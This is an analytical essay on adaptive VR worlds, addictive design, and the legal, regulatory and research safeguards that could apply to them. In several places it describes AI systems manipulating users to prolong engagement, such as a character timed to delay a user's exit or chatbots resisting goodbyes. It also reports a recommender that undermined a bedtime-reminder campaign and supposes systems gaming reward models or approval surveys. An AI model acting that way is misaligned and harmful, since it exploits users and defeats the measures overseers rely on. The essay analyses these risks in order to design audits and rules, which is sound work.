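The plaintiffs in the case argued that the design of the platforms was at fault, not the content. This argument avoids Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore focused on the companies' own design choices, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. They argued that a careful company would have foreseen that these features could harm children, and would have changed them or warned people.

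Design is hard to separate from content in practice. In 2023, in an early ruling on related federal lawsuits, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined the features one by one. She allowed product-defect claims about weak parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their own use. But she blocked such claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote engagement, because fixing those would change how the platforms publish other people's posts.

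Section 230 would probably protect an AI-generated world less than a video feed. When a character asks Dana to help with a bridge, no other user wrote the request, so the company can't easily claim it only published someone else's words.

The constitutional right to free speech would give a company a stronger defence. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech. A developer could argue that changing a story to keep a player interested is part of writing it, much as a novelist ends a chapter on a cliffhanger. The counterargument is that a novelist doesn't watch each reader and rewrite the page when they are about to stop reading. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Courts have not settled how far the protection extends to software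 that tailors its writing to each user.

The scientific objection to the verdict is that the evidence doesn't show that social media features cause addiction. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises social media addiction, and much of the research is correlational. Meta also argued that the plaintiff's difficulties had other causes. The objection is a serious one if the verdict is treated as a scientific finding, but a civil jury only has to decide whether one person was more likely than not harmed, whatever the average effect across a population. Even that is hard to judge, because nobody can observe how the plaintiff would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube.

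Proving a similar case against an adaptive game would be harder. A court can examine an endless feed, which works in much the same way for every user. In Dana's game, the feature that kept her playing might have appeared once, for her alone, at 11:40 on a Wednesday. Her lawyers would need detailed records of what the system sensed and changed, which the company might not have kept. They could instead argue that the defect was the system's objective, which was the same for every player.

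### The states' settlement with Meta

A group of US states sued Meta in 2023, claiming that the design of Facebook and Instagram drove compulsive use by children and that the company had misled the public about the risks. Judge Gonzalez Rogers mostly denied both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The first trial, for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland on August 18, 2026.

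The trial lasted just over a week. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

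The judge approved the main agreement the same day, after questioning lawyers about its details, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the case produced no ruling on whether its design was illegal. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

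- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the limit will drop to one hour and the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am.

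About $5 billion of the payment also depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The other $12 billion is guaranteed. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The product changes may therefore matter more than the payment.

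Meta has six months from August 26 to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will reduce compulsive use. The Chinese results suggest that the two-hour limit could reduce time on the apps if Meta can tell who is under 18. Under the settlement, Meta has a year to meet accuracy thresholds for separating children, teenagers and adults.

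Critics quoted by Bansal and Hendrix object that the settlement doesn't address endless scrolling and relies too much on parents. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data. Most of the auditor's recommendations won't be binding, but Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The audit reports will apparently be confidential, so outside researchers may not learn whether the changes worked. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

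Meta agreed to some restrictions that a state might have trouble imposing by law. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, a California requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court left most of the state's restrictions on addictive feeds in place.

The settlement's time limits would also make sense for an adaptive game, but its rules about features would be harder to transfer. Hiding a like count works because the count looks the same to everyone. An AI character could supply the same social approval by telling Dana that everyone admires her bridge. The option of a non-personalised feed also requires content that exists without personalisation, such as recent posts in order. If the system generates the world for Dana, the company would have to build a standard version before she could choose it. The new limits cover Facebook and Instagram, so they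 wouldn't restrict a game on Meta's Quest headsets.

### European rules on manipulation and addictive design

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning the behaviour that makes an adaptive system worrying. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
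- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

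The Act's introductory text mentions virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person perceives. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example of illegal exploitation in which a game uses AI to analyse each child's behaviour and offers personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play.

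These bans don't depend on a fixed design or a list of features, so they work better than the other rules for a system that differs for every user. But a violation would be hard to prove. Dana's friendly character told no lies, and staying up late once is not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that the technique was still manipulative and that harm was likely to build up over many nights. The second ban might not cover Dana at all, because loneliness or a bad day at work isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities.

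The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over the addictive potential of a TikTok scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok then permanently withdrew the scheme from the EU.

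In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main design breached the DSA. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also said that TikTok had given too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok disputed the finding, which was not a final decision.

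The DSA's duty to assess risks suits an adaptive system fairly well because the company has to examine whatever its own system does. But the DSA's platform rules apply only to services that share users' content with the public. A large social VR world could qualify, but a single-player game that generates all its own content probably would not, even if many people played it.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill this gap because it would update consumer law, which also covers games. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act covered addictive design and unfair personalisation, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on a law. That law would apply to Dana's game if it banned using personal data to delay a user's exit, but not if it only banned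 endless scrolling.

### Rules for AI companions

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Both address risks from AI companions, but the Chinese draft does much more about dependence.

| | California's law | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | At least every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | After two hours of continuous use, for all users |
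| Dependence | No general duty to monitor it | Companies must assess users' dependence and step in when it is severe |
| Design goals | No ban on maximising engagement | Companies may not aim to replace social contact or cause addiction |
| Leaving | No specific rule | Companies may not obstruct users who want to leave |
| Size threshold | None | Security assessment at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users |

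California also requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and to have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision.

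California's law could apply to some game characters. It exempts a video game bot only if the bot sticks to topics related to the game and can't discuss topics like mental health. A character who can talk with Dana about her bad day at work would probably fall outside the exemption. But the law would not require the game to remind her to take a break, because she is an adult.

China's draft ban on addictive design goals suits an adaptive system better because it covers the objective, which is the same for all users even when their experiences differ. But a company could truthfully say that it aimed to maximise minutes of use, not to cause addiction. The draft's ban on obstructing users who want to leave might also not cover the friendly character, who appears before Dana has tried to leave.

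Both sets of rules base break reminders on continuous use, which is a poor guide to attachment. In the UK chatbot trial, sadness at parting grew over a month of 5–10 minute chats, which were too short to trigger either the two-hour or the three-hour reminder.

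## How safeguards would change when the environment adapts in real time

An adaptive world could replace a banned feature, such as a loot box, with another way to keep the same person playing. Safeguards would therefore have to cover what stays the same for all users: the data the system may use, its objective, the actions it may never take, the limits it can't change and the records it keeps.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards in an immersive world that adapts to its users. Claims about how they would work there are inferences from simpler products, mainly video feeds, chatbots, phones and online gambling.

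| Stage of the loop | Safeguard | Who has proposed something similar | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the user | No neural or bodily data to raise engagement | UNESCO and the sponsors of the US MIND Act, in part | None |
| Infer a state | Look for signs of harm as well as boredom | Gambling regulators | Accuracy tests on betting records |
| Choose a change | Reward delayed approval instead of use | Kleinberg and colleagues; Kanwal and Tran | Comparisons of immediate and later ratings |
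| Present the change | Ban some actions when a user tries to leave, and enforce time limits | China's draft rules; Chalkidis and Søgaard | Self-set limits on phones |
| Measure again | Let outsiders see the objective and logs | Gambling researchers | None |

### Data the system may not use to hold people

Under this rule, a game could use Dana's pulse to slow the movement when she felt sick, but not to keep her playing longer. As argued earlier, the rule would have to apply even with her consent, and a recent English case shows why.

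A problem gambler known as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and its targeted marketing, which he said had made him gamble and lose more. A High Court judge found that his consent was not free enough to be valid, partly because of his gambling problem. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that the test of consent is objective, so a company doesn't have to prove what was in a customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant. It also rejected the argument that the company's knowledge of the gambling problem matters.

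The ruling interprets data protection law as it stood between 2017 and 2019, and the case has gone back to the High Court. But under a similar law, agreement from a player who was struggling to stop would probably still count as consent.

Because play records and conversation reveal so much, a broader rule would forbid using any data to predict that someone is about to stop and then delay them. An auditor could check for this by feeding the system a false signal, such as a simulated glance at the exit menu. If the system sent a friendly character every time, the company would find it hard to claim that the timing was a coincidence.

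### An objective that waits until the next day

A system could earn its reward from what users think of a session later, when they are no longer in it. Suppose Dana's headset maker asks her at lunchtime whether she is glad she played as long as she did. The system scores +1 if she is, −1 if she wishes she had stopped earlier and 0 if she has no view. At 11:40 on a Wednesday, it might predict:

- friendly character: a 40% chance of +1 and a 60% chance of −1, for an expected score of −0.2
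- a good place to save: a 70% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −1, for an expected score of +0.6

It would offer her the save point, although sending the character would have added 19 minutes of play. On a Saturday, when she can sleep late, the same system might send the character. The main advantage of this objective over a simple time limit is that it doesn't treat all extra play as bad.

Some evidence suggests that the delay matters. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues, much like Kleinberg and colleagues, that clicks and views mostly capture fast, emotional reactions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers immediately and again later, and found that the two judgements often differed. That study concerned advice that people could act on, and the difference between immediate and later judgements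 might be smaller or larger for a game.

The choice of date also affects the result. Kanwal and Tran define their standard of reflective endorsement as:

endorsement = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is everything that happened to the user, θ_T is what the user wants at a later time T, and D measures how much a person with those wants approves of what happened. If T is the next morning, Dana might regret a late night. If T is a year later, her preferences may have shifted so that she approves of it. A company could ask new users what part they want the game to play in their lives, then show them their answers months later. This would reveal a large change, though it wouldn't settle which answer should count.

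*Compass* (2026), a paper on social media feeds (not the chatbot test *CoMPASS*), argues that people work out what they want from a feed through repeated reflection and can't state it on demand. One survey at sign-up would therefore not be enough. But daily questions would annoy people, and one answer a day is very little feedback for a system that makes hundreds of decisions in an evening. Companies would probably train a second model to predict users' approval and use its predictions to reward the system. The system could then exploit that model's errors.

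### What happens when a user tries to leave

The clearest candidates for a ban are actions that intensify the experience after someone tries to leave, such as offering a rare prize or having a character plead with them to stay. Experiments with companion chatbots have shown that such tactics can prolong a chat after the user says goodbye.

A list of banned tactics would soon become outdated, because a system that generates its own content could find tactics that aren't on it. Freezing adaptation when a player tries to leave would be simpler. Once Dana opened the exit menu or said she wanted to stop, the game would follow the same fixed script it uses for everyone, with a save, a short goodbye and a way out. Auditors could test this by leaving the game many times from accounts with different histories.

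Like China's draft ban on obstructing exits, this would miss the friendly character, who approached Dana before she tried to leave. A system that couldn't act after she opened the menu would have a stronger incentive to act just before. Auditors would need to compare when characters approach players, across many users. If characters normally approached a player once every 20 minutes, but four times as often in the five minutes before a predicted exit, the system would be delaying exits even though each approach looked harmless.

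### Limits the system cannot renegotiate

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose, but do not test, two kinds of measures to help people disengage from AI assistants: soft ones, which suggest a break, and hard ones, which enforce a quota. They expect people with an addiction to ignore the soft ones. They point out that quotas are already common, because free AI services stop responding for several hours once a user reaches a limit. Companies do this to save money, but the same mechanism could protect users.

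One problem with quotas set by a company or government is that they treat everyone alike. Limits that users choose for themselves largely avoid this problem, and they reduced phone use in the trial by Allcott and colleagues. The headset should enforce the limit so that the game can't get users to reconsider it. It would also help if users could lower the limit immediately but had to wait until the next day to raise it.

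The system could still work around such a limit. It might learn that players who stop in the middle of an exciting scene choose a higher limit the next day, and then end every session on a cliffhanger. A possible remedy is to warn the player ten minutes before the end and keep the system from adapting the game during those ten minutes.

### When a reminder becomes training data

The best evidence that an adaptive system can undermine a safeguard comes from the social-good campaign mentioned earlier. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a group whose feeds were more likely to show one of these videos between 1 and 5 am. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analysed 200,000 of the platform's users and found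 that late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%.

The researchers attribute this to what the recommender learned about some users, who liked celebrity content more than it had predicted but had rarely been shown any. The reminders revealed this interest, so the system began showing those users more celebrity entertainment, although nobody had instructed it to defeat the campaign.

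The size of the effect calls for some caution. Only 18.5% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of other users, and the platform boosted a reminder only until it had appeared once. A rise of almost 15% averaged over the whole group would therefore mean a very large change among the people who saw one. Repeating the experiment on a second platform would be useful. The experiment also can't show how well a plain message without a celebrity would have worked.

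The system running an adaptive world should not learn from how users respond to its own safeguards. A company could exclude those responses from training, though this would be hard to do completely. If Dana ignored a reminder and played until two, her extra play would still appear in the ordinary usage records.

### Access to the objective and logs

Outsiders can't judge an adaptive system from a copy of the game, because each player sees something different. They would need to know the system's objective and see a log of what it sensed, what it inferred, which options it considered and the result it predicted for each. For Dana's Wednesday night, a useful log would show that the system chose the friendly character because it predicted she would stay longer. That record would be much stronger evidence of intent than a video of the character asking for help.

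A lack of such access has already limited research on gambling. In *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial systems that try to detect harmful gambling. They could not properly assess the commercial systems because the public descriptions contained only general details and promotional material. They call for models that regulators can oversee and evaluate.

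Complete logs would contain intimate details of how people spend their evenings, so they should not be published, but accredited auditors could examine them in a secure system. Companies have a fair reason to keep their methods from competitors, but a regulator can know that a system maximises the time people spend using it without publishing its code.

### How to test for harm

The most direct test is the randomised trial suggested earlier, with an adaptive and a fixed version of the same world. The two versions would need to be equally good, since people might play the adaptive one longer because it had more to offer. One solution, based on the sham feedback in the EEG experiment, is to give each person in the comparison group the changes that the system had chosen for someone else. Both groups would then see similar characters and events, but only the adaptive group would get them in response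 to their own behaviour.

The researchers would track four outcomes:

- **Wanting:** several times a week, at moments when people are not playing, a phone message asks how strong their urge to play is.
- **Liking:** people rate each session when it ends and again the next day.
- **Failed attempts to stop:** people say beforehand when they plan to finish, and each week whether they have tried to cut down. At the end, everyone tries to take a week off.
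- **Sleep:** a wristband records when people fall asleep and wake up.

If wanting rose while liking stayed flat, as seemed to happen for some people in the UK chatbot trial, that would be an early warning. Failed attempts to stop would be closer to the harm itself. A few weeks might be long enough to detect the early warning, but not the failed attempts to stop. Most of the effect of Kuaishou's new recommender appeared only after day 80, so six months would be a better length for the main trial.

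The number of people needed depends on how rare the harm is. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If compulsive use affects 2% of people with the fixed version and 3% with the adaptive one:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
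- 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0487
- n = 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 people per group

If a product raised the share of users with a problem from 2% to 3%, there would be about four cases in one group and six in the other in a trial with 200 people per group, and the trial would have at best a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. A company could run that trial, truthfully report no significant increase and release the product. Among a million users, that increase would mean 10,000 more people with a problem.

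Even 3,800 people per group would be enough only if the researchers identified every case correctly. With the questionnaire described earlier, which caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, the measured rates would be 6.7% and 7.55%. Because the gap between the groups is smaller and the false cases add noise, the trial would need about 14,400 people per group. Interviewing high scorers would remove many of the false cases and could be cheaper than recruiting another 20,000 people.

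A study of overruns needs far fewer people. If the time people play past their planned finish has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect an average difference of six minutes. A small trial before release could therefore look for longer overruns, rising urges and lost sleep, but it couldn't rule out a rare disorder. After release, the company could keep a random 1% of a million users on the fixed version as a comparison group of 10,000, although people who learned they had the plainer version might complain or leave.

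Excluding people with a history of gaming disorder or depression from such trials would protect them, but they may be the people whom an adaptive world harms most. One compromise is to start with low-risk adults and add others only if the first results look safe, with weekly checks and an independent board that can stop the trial.

### How gambling companies detect harm

Online gambling is the closest working precedent, because companies already monitor customers' behaviour for signs of harm and sometimes intervene. Marionneau and colleagues list 11 European countries with legal provisions or principles on a duty of care. The Dutch regulator, for example, tells companies to watch for people who gamble for more than six hours in a day.

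In October 2025, Europe's standards organisation, CEN, approved a common list of warning signs of harmful online gambling (*Online gambling*, 2025). SoloAzar's *New European Standard Addresses Gambling Addiction Indicators* (2026) reports that the list has nine signs, including changes in bet size, the speed of play and cancelled withdrawals. Cancelling a withdrawal is a little like reversing an exit from an immersive experience. But according to BSI's *Online gambling markers of harm*, the standard doesn't set a threshold for action or say what to do when a customer shows the signs.

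The detection models are useful but often wrong. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, matched account records with survey answers from 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Models that used only account data gave a randomly chosen high-risk customer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen lower-risk one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty days of records worked about as well as six months.

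Adding survey questions about how many gambling accounts people had and how satisfied they were with their gambling raised the score to 85%. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes an earlier study of online casino players in which two kinds of model reached 73% and 67%.

A score of 75% still leaves many false alarms. The University of Sydney's summary of the Australian study gives ranges for the models' results:

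- They caught 65–76% of high-risk customers.
- They correctly cleared 71–84% of the others.
- Of the customers they flagged, 33–50% were actually at high risk.

The last figure would be much worse in a game where fewer players have a problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 players have one, and a model performs at the top of the first two ranges. It would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag 157 others, so only about 9% of the players it flagged would have a problem.

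Companies can also set thresholds so high that they miss almost everyone. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation in which fewer than 1% of sports bettors exceeded any risk threshold. They also found that most models identify harm that has already happened, and that those that predict future harm usually predict only about a day ahead. All 31 studies combined their data into longer periods, which would make it hard to respond within a session. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) argues for common tests, which would at least let regulators compare systems.

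### Whether contacting gamblers helps

The strongest test of an intervention comes from Norway's state-owned gambling company. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most in a year. The researchers formed groups of three similar people and randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. On the phone, staff asked people to guess how much they had lost, offered to tell them the real figure and explained how to set limits. The average call took six minutes.

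Over the next 12 months, expected losses, calculated from people's bets and the odds of each game, fell by:

- 30% after a phone call
- 13% after a letter
- 7% with no contact

That is a large and lasting effect for a six-minute call. However, the results appear to cover only the 596 groups in which both the call and the letter reached the right person, and people who answer such a call may be easier to help. The trial measured financial losses rather than loss of control, although losing less money clearly benefits most people in this group.

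Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, compared 1,420 Swedish customers who answered a call with 1,504 whom the company couldn't reach. Those who answered were more likely to set limits (10% versus 5%) and to ban themselves from gambling (11% versus 8%), but the two groups may already have differed before the calls. In the Netherlands, *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* found that people spent less time and money after an email or a call, and that emails seemed to work as well as calls. If so, a company could use email to contact far more people at little cost.

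An adaptive game could offer a similar conversation, but the caller should probably be a person, or at least software separate from the game. If the same advice came from a character Dana has grown fond of, it could feel like a rejection or become another reason to talk to the character. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared these options.

### Detecting harm needs the data that privacy rules restrict

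A company has to monitor a player closely to notice that she is losing sleep or becoming depressed, and privacy law is meant to prevent such monitoring. The European gambling standard therefore lets companies omit a marker of harm wherever the law forbids the data it requires. This respects privacy, but the same customer could get less protection in one country than in another.

A company that can use its data to identify people at risk can also use it to identify its most persistent customers. Marionneau and colleagues describe a commercial product, Bet Buddy, that offers a single customer segmentation algorithm for targeted help, for promotions and for keeping customers from leaving. *Unmasking Risky Habits* used the same kind of betting records to predict who would return within days and who would gamble intensively, and both predictions worked well.

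The intervention with the best evidence used very little data, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. The Norwegian company selected people by how much they had lost, without modelling their emotions. An adaptive game could start with what it already records, such as play after midnight, reversed exits and attempts to raise a limit. It could also keep the harm detector's output from the part of the system that chooses characters and events.

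Hours of play would be a poor trigger for severe interventions. Griffiths's two players would both have set off an alarm, although only one had a problem. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a friendly message or a call, but it could do a lot if it locks the player's account. Given the 9% figure above, gentle and voluntary help seems justified, but automatic exclusion does not.

### Adults who choose a virtual life

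Some adults may want to spend most of their time in an absorbing virtual world, and it isn't obvious that anyone should stop them. A person with a painful illness or few friends nearby might have a better life there than outside.

The best-known argument about such a choice is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought people had good reasons not to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that humans didn't make.

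One reply is that people may refuse because they prefer whatever they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and could now leave. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. That is hard to explain if nearly everyone values reality above all else. However, over half still chose to leave, and people's answers to a strange hypothetical may not predict what they would do.

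Another reply, from David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022), is that virtual worlds differ from Nozick's machine because users know where they are, make real choices and can form real relationships with each other, so life in a virtual world can be meaningful. This argument works well for a social world such as VRChat, but less well for a world in which every companion is software and a system chooses events to keep the user there, because the user's achievements and friendships then depend on what serves the system's objective.

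Nozick's argument is about what makes a life go well, not what the law should forbid, and he opposed paternalism in the same book. His thought experiment also includes a safeguard. Every two years, the person leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years of experiences.

Autonomy is a strong argument against banning absorbing worlds or limiting every adult to two hours a day, but it has little force against the other safeguards. Someone who truly wants to play for ten hours loses nothing if the system can't interfere when they decide to stop. Self-set limits and honest information give people more control over their lives.

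The exit rules would not help a user like the one described earlier, who after a year sincerely wants to spend every night in the virtual world. Overriding that person's judgement would need a better reason than other people's dislike of virtual life. If the system changed what the user wants, preventing that by regulating the system's objective from the start would have been easier than deciding later whose wishes should count.

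### The same adaptation could treat people

A blanket ban on real-time adaptation could block useful treatments that use the same closed loop as Dana's game with a different objective. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes "just-in-time" support, in which software uses phone, sensor and behavioural data to detect when someone is at risk and offers help then. A clinic appointment every two weeks can easily miss those moments.

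VR treatments already use some of the same methods as games. *Treating Behavioral Addictions With Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality* describes one study in which young people practised turning down avatars who invited them to play, and their craving responses fell. In another, participants rehearsed stopping a game immediately and weighed the benefits and drawbacks. Such practice could have prepared Dana for the friendly character.

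That review concludes that VR is effective for gaming and gambling problems and reports no adverse effects, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only two of its nine studies were randomised trials, and one of those used sports games on an Xbox Kinect, which has no headset. In one study, a single session of exposure to a virtual gambling room did not reduce the urge to gamble.

*Clinical Relevance of Immersive Virtual Reality in the Assessment and Treatment* (Langener, Van Der Nagel et al., 2021) reviewed 36 articles on headsets and addiction, most of them about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and came to a less favourable conclusion. Treatments that exposed people to tempting scenes had no effect or made things worse. Other approaches, such as teaching people to associate the temptation with something unpleasant, had positive results, but the studies were generally poor. The review also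 found that virtual scenes can reliably provoke craving, which would be as useful to a company that wanted people to come back as it is to a therapist.

A rule based on what a system is designed to achieve would separate treatment from entertainment better than a rule based on its technology. Successful treatment usually ends, so developers should reward a therapeutic system when the patient copes without it. A company could misuse an exemption by calling its game a wellness product, which is a good reason to limit exemptions to systems with medical approval or a proper clinical trial. Therapy apps also need people to attend sessions, so even their developers might be tempted to count use as success.

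### Satisfying the measure and missing its purpose

Any measure that regulators adopt gives companies a reason to improve the score by the cheapest route. Delayed approval is a good example. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users regret how much they play. If 60% of satisfied users answer the survey but only 20% of those with regrets do:

- satisfied users who answer: 0.6 × 950 = 570
- users with regrets who answer: 0.2 × 50 = 10
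- apparent share with regrets: 10 / 580 = 1.7%

The true share is 5%. The company could skew the survey's result without falsifying anything, by sending it on Saturdays, having a favourite character ask the questions or leaving out people who had deleted their accounts. An adaptive system might find such methods by itself if its reward depended on the answers. For example, it might give players a pleasant surprise shortly before each survey.

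Limits and exit rules have similar gaps. A game could let people leave immediately, then send messages to bring them back or move them to a phone version that the headset's limit didn't cover. The gambling thresholds that almost nobody reached may be another example, although they could be the result of poor design rather than bad faith.

The most promising response is to withhold some measures from the system. An independent body could survey a random sample of users, including former users, without telling the company the questions or dates in advance. The system would train on one measure, and the regulator would judge it on others, such as sleep and failed attempts to stop. If users' approval rose while their sleep got worse, the regulator would have a reason to ask for the logs.
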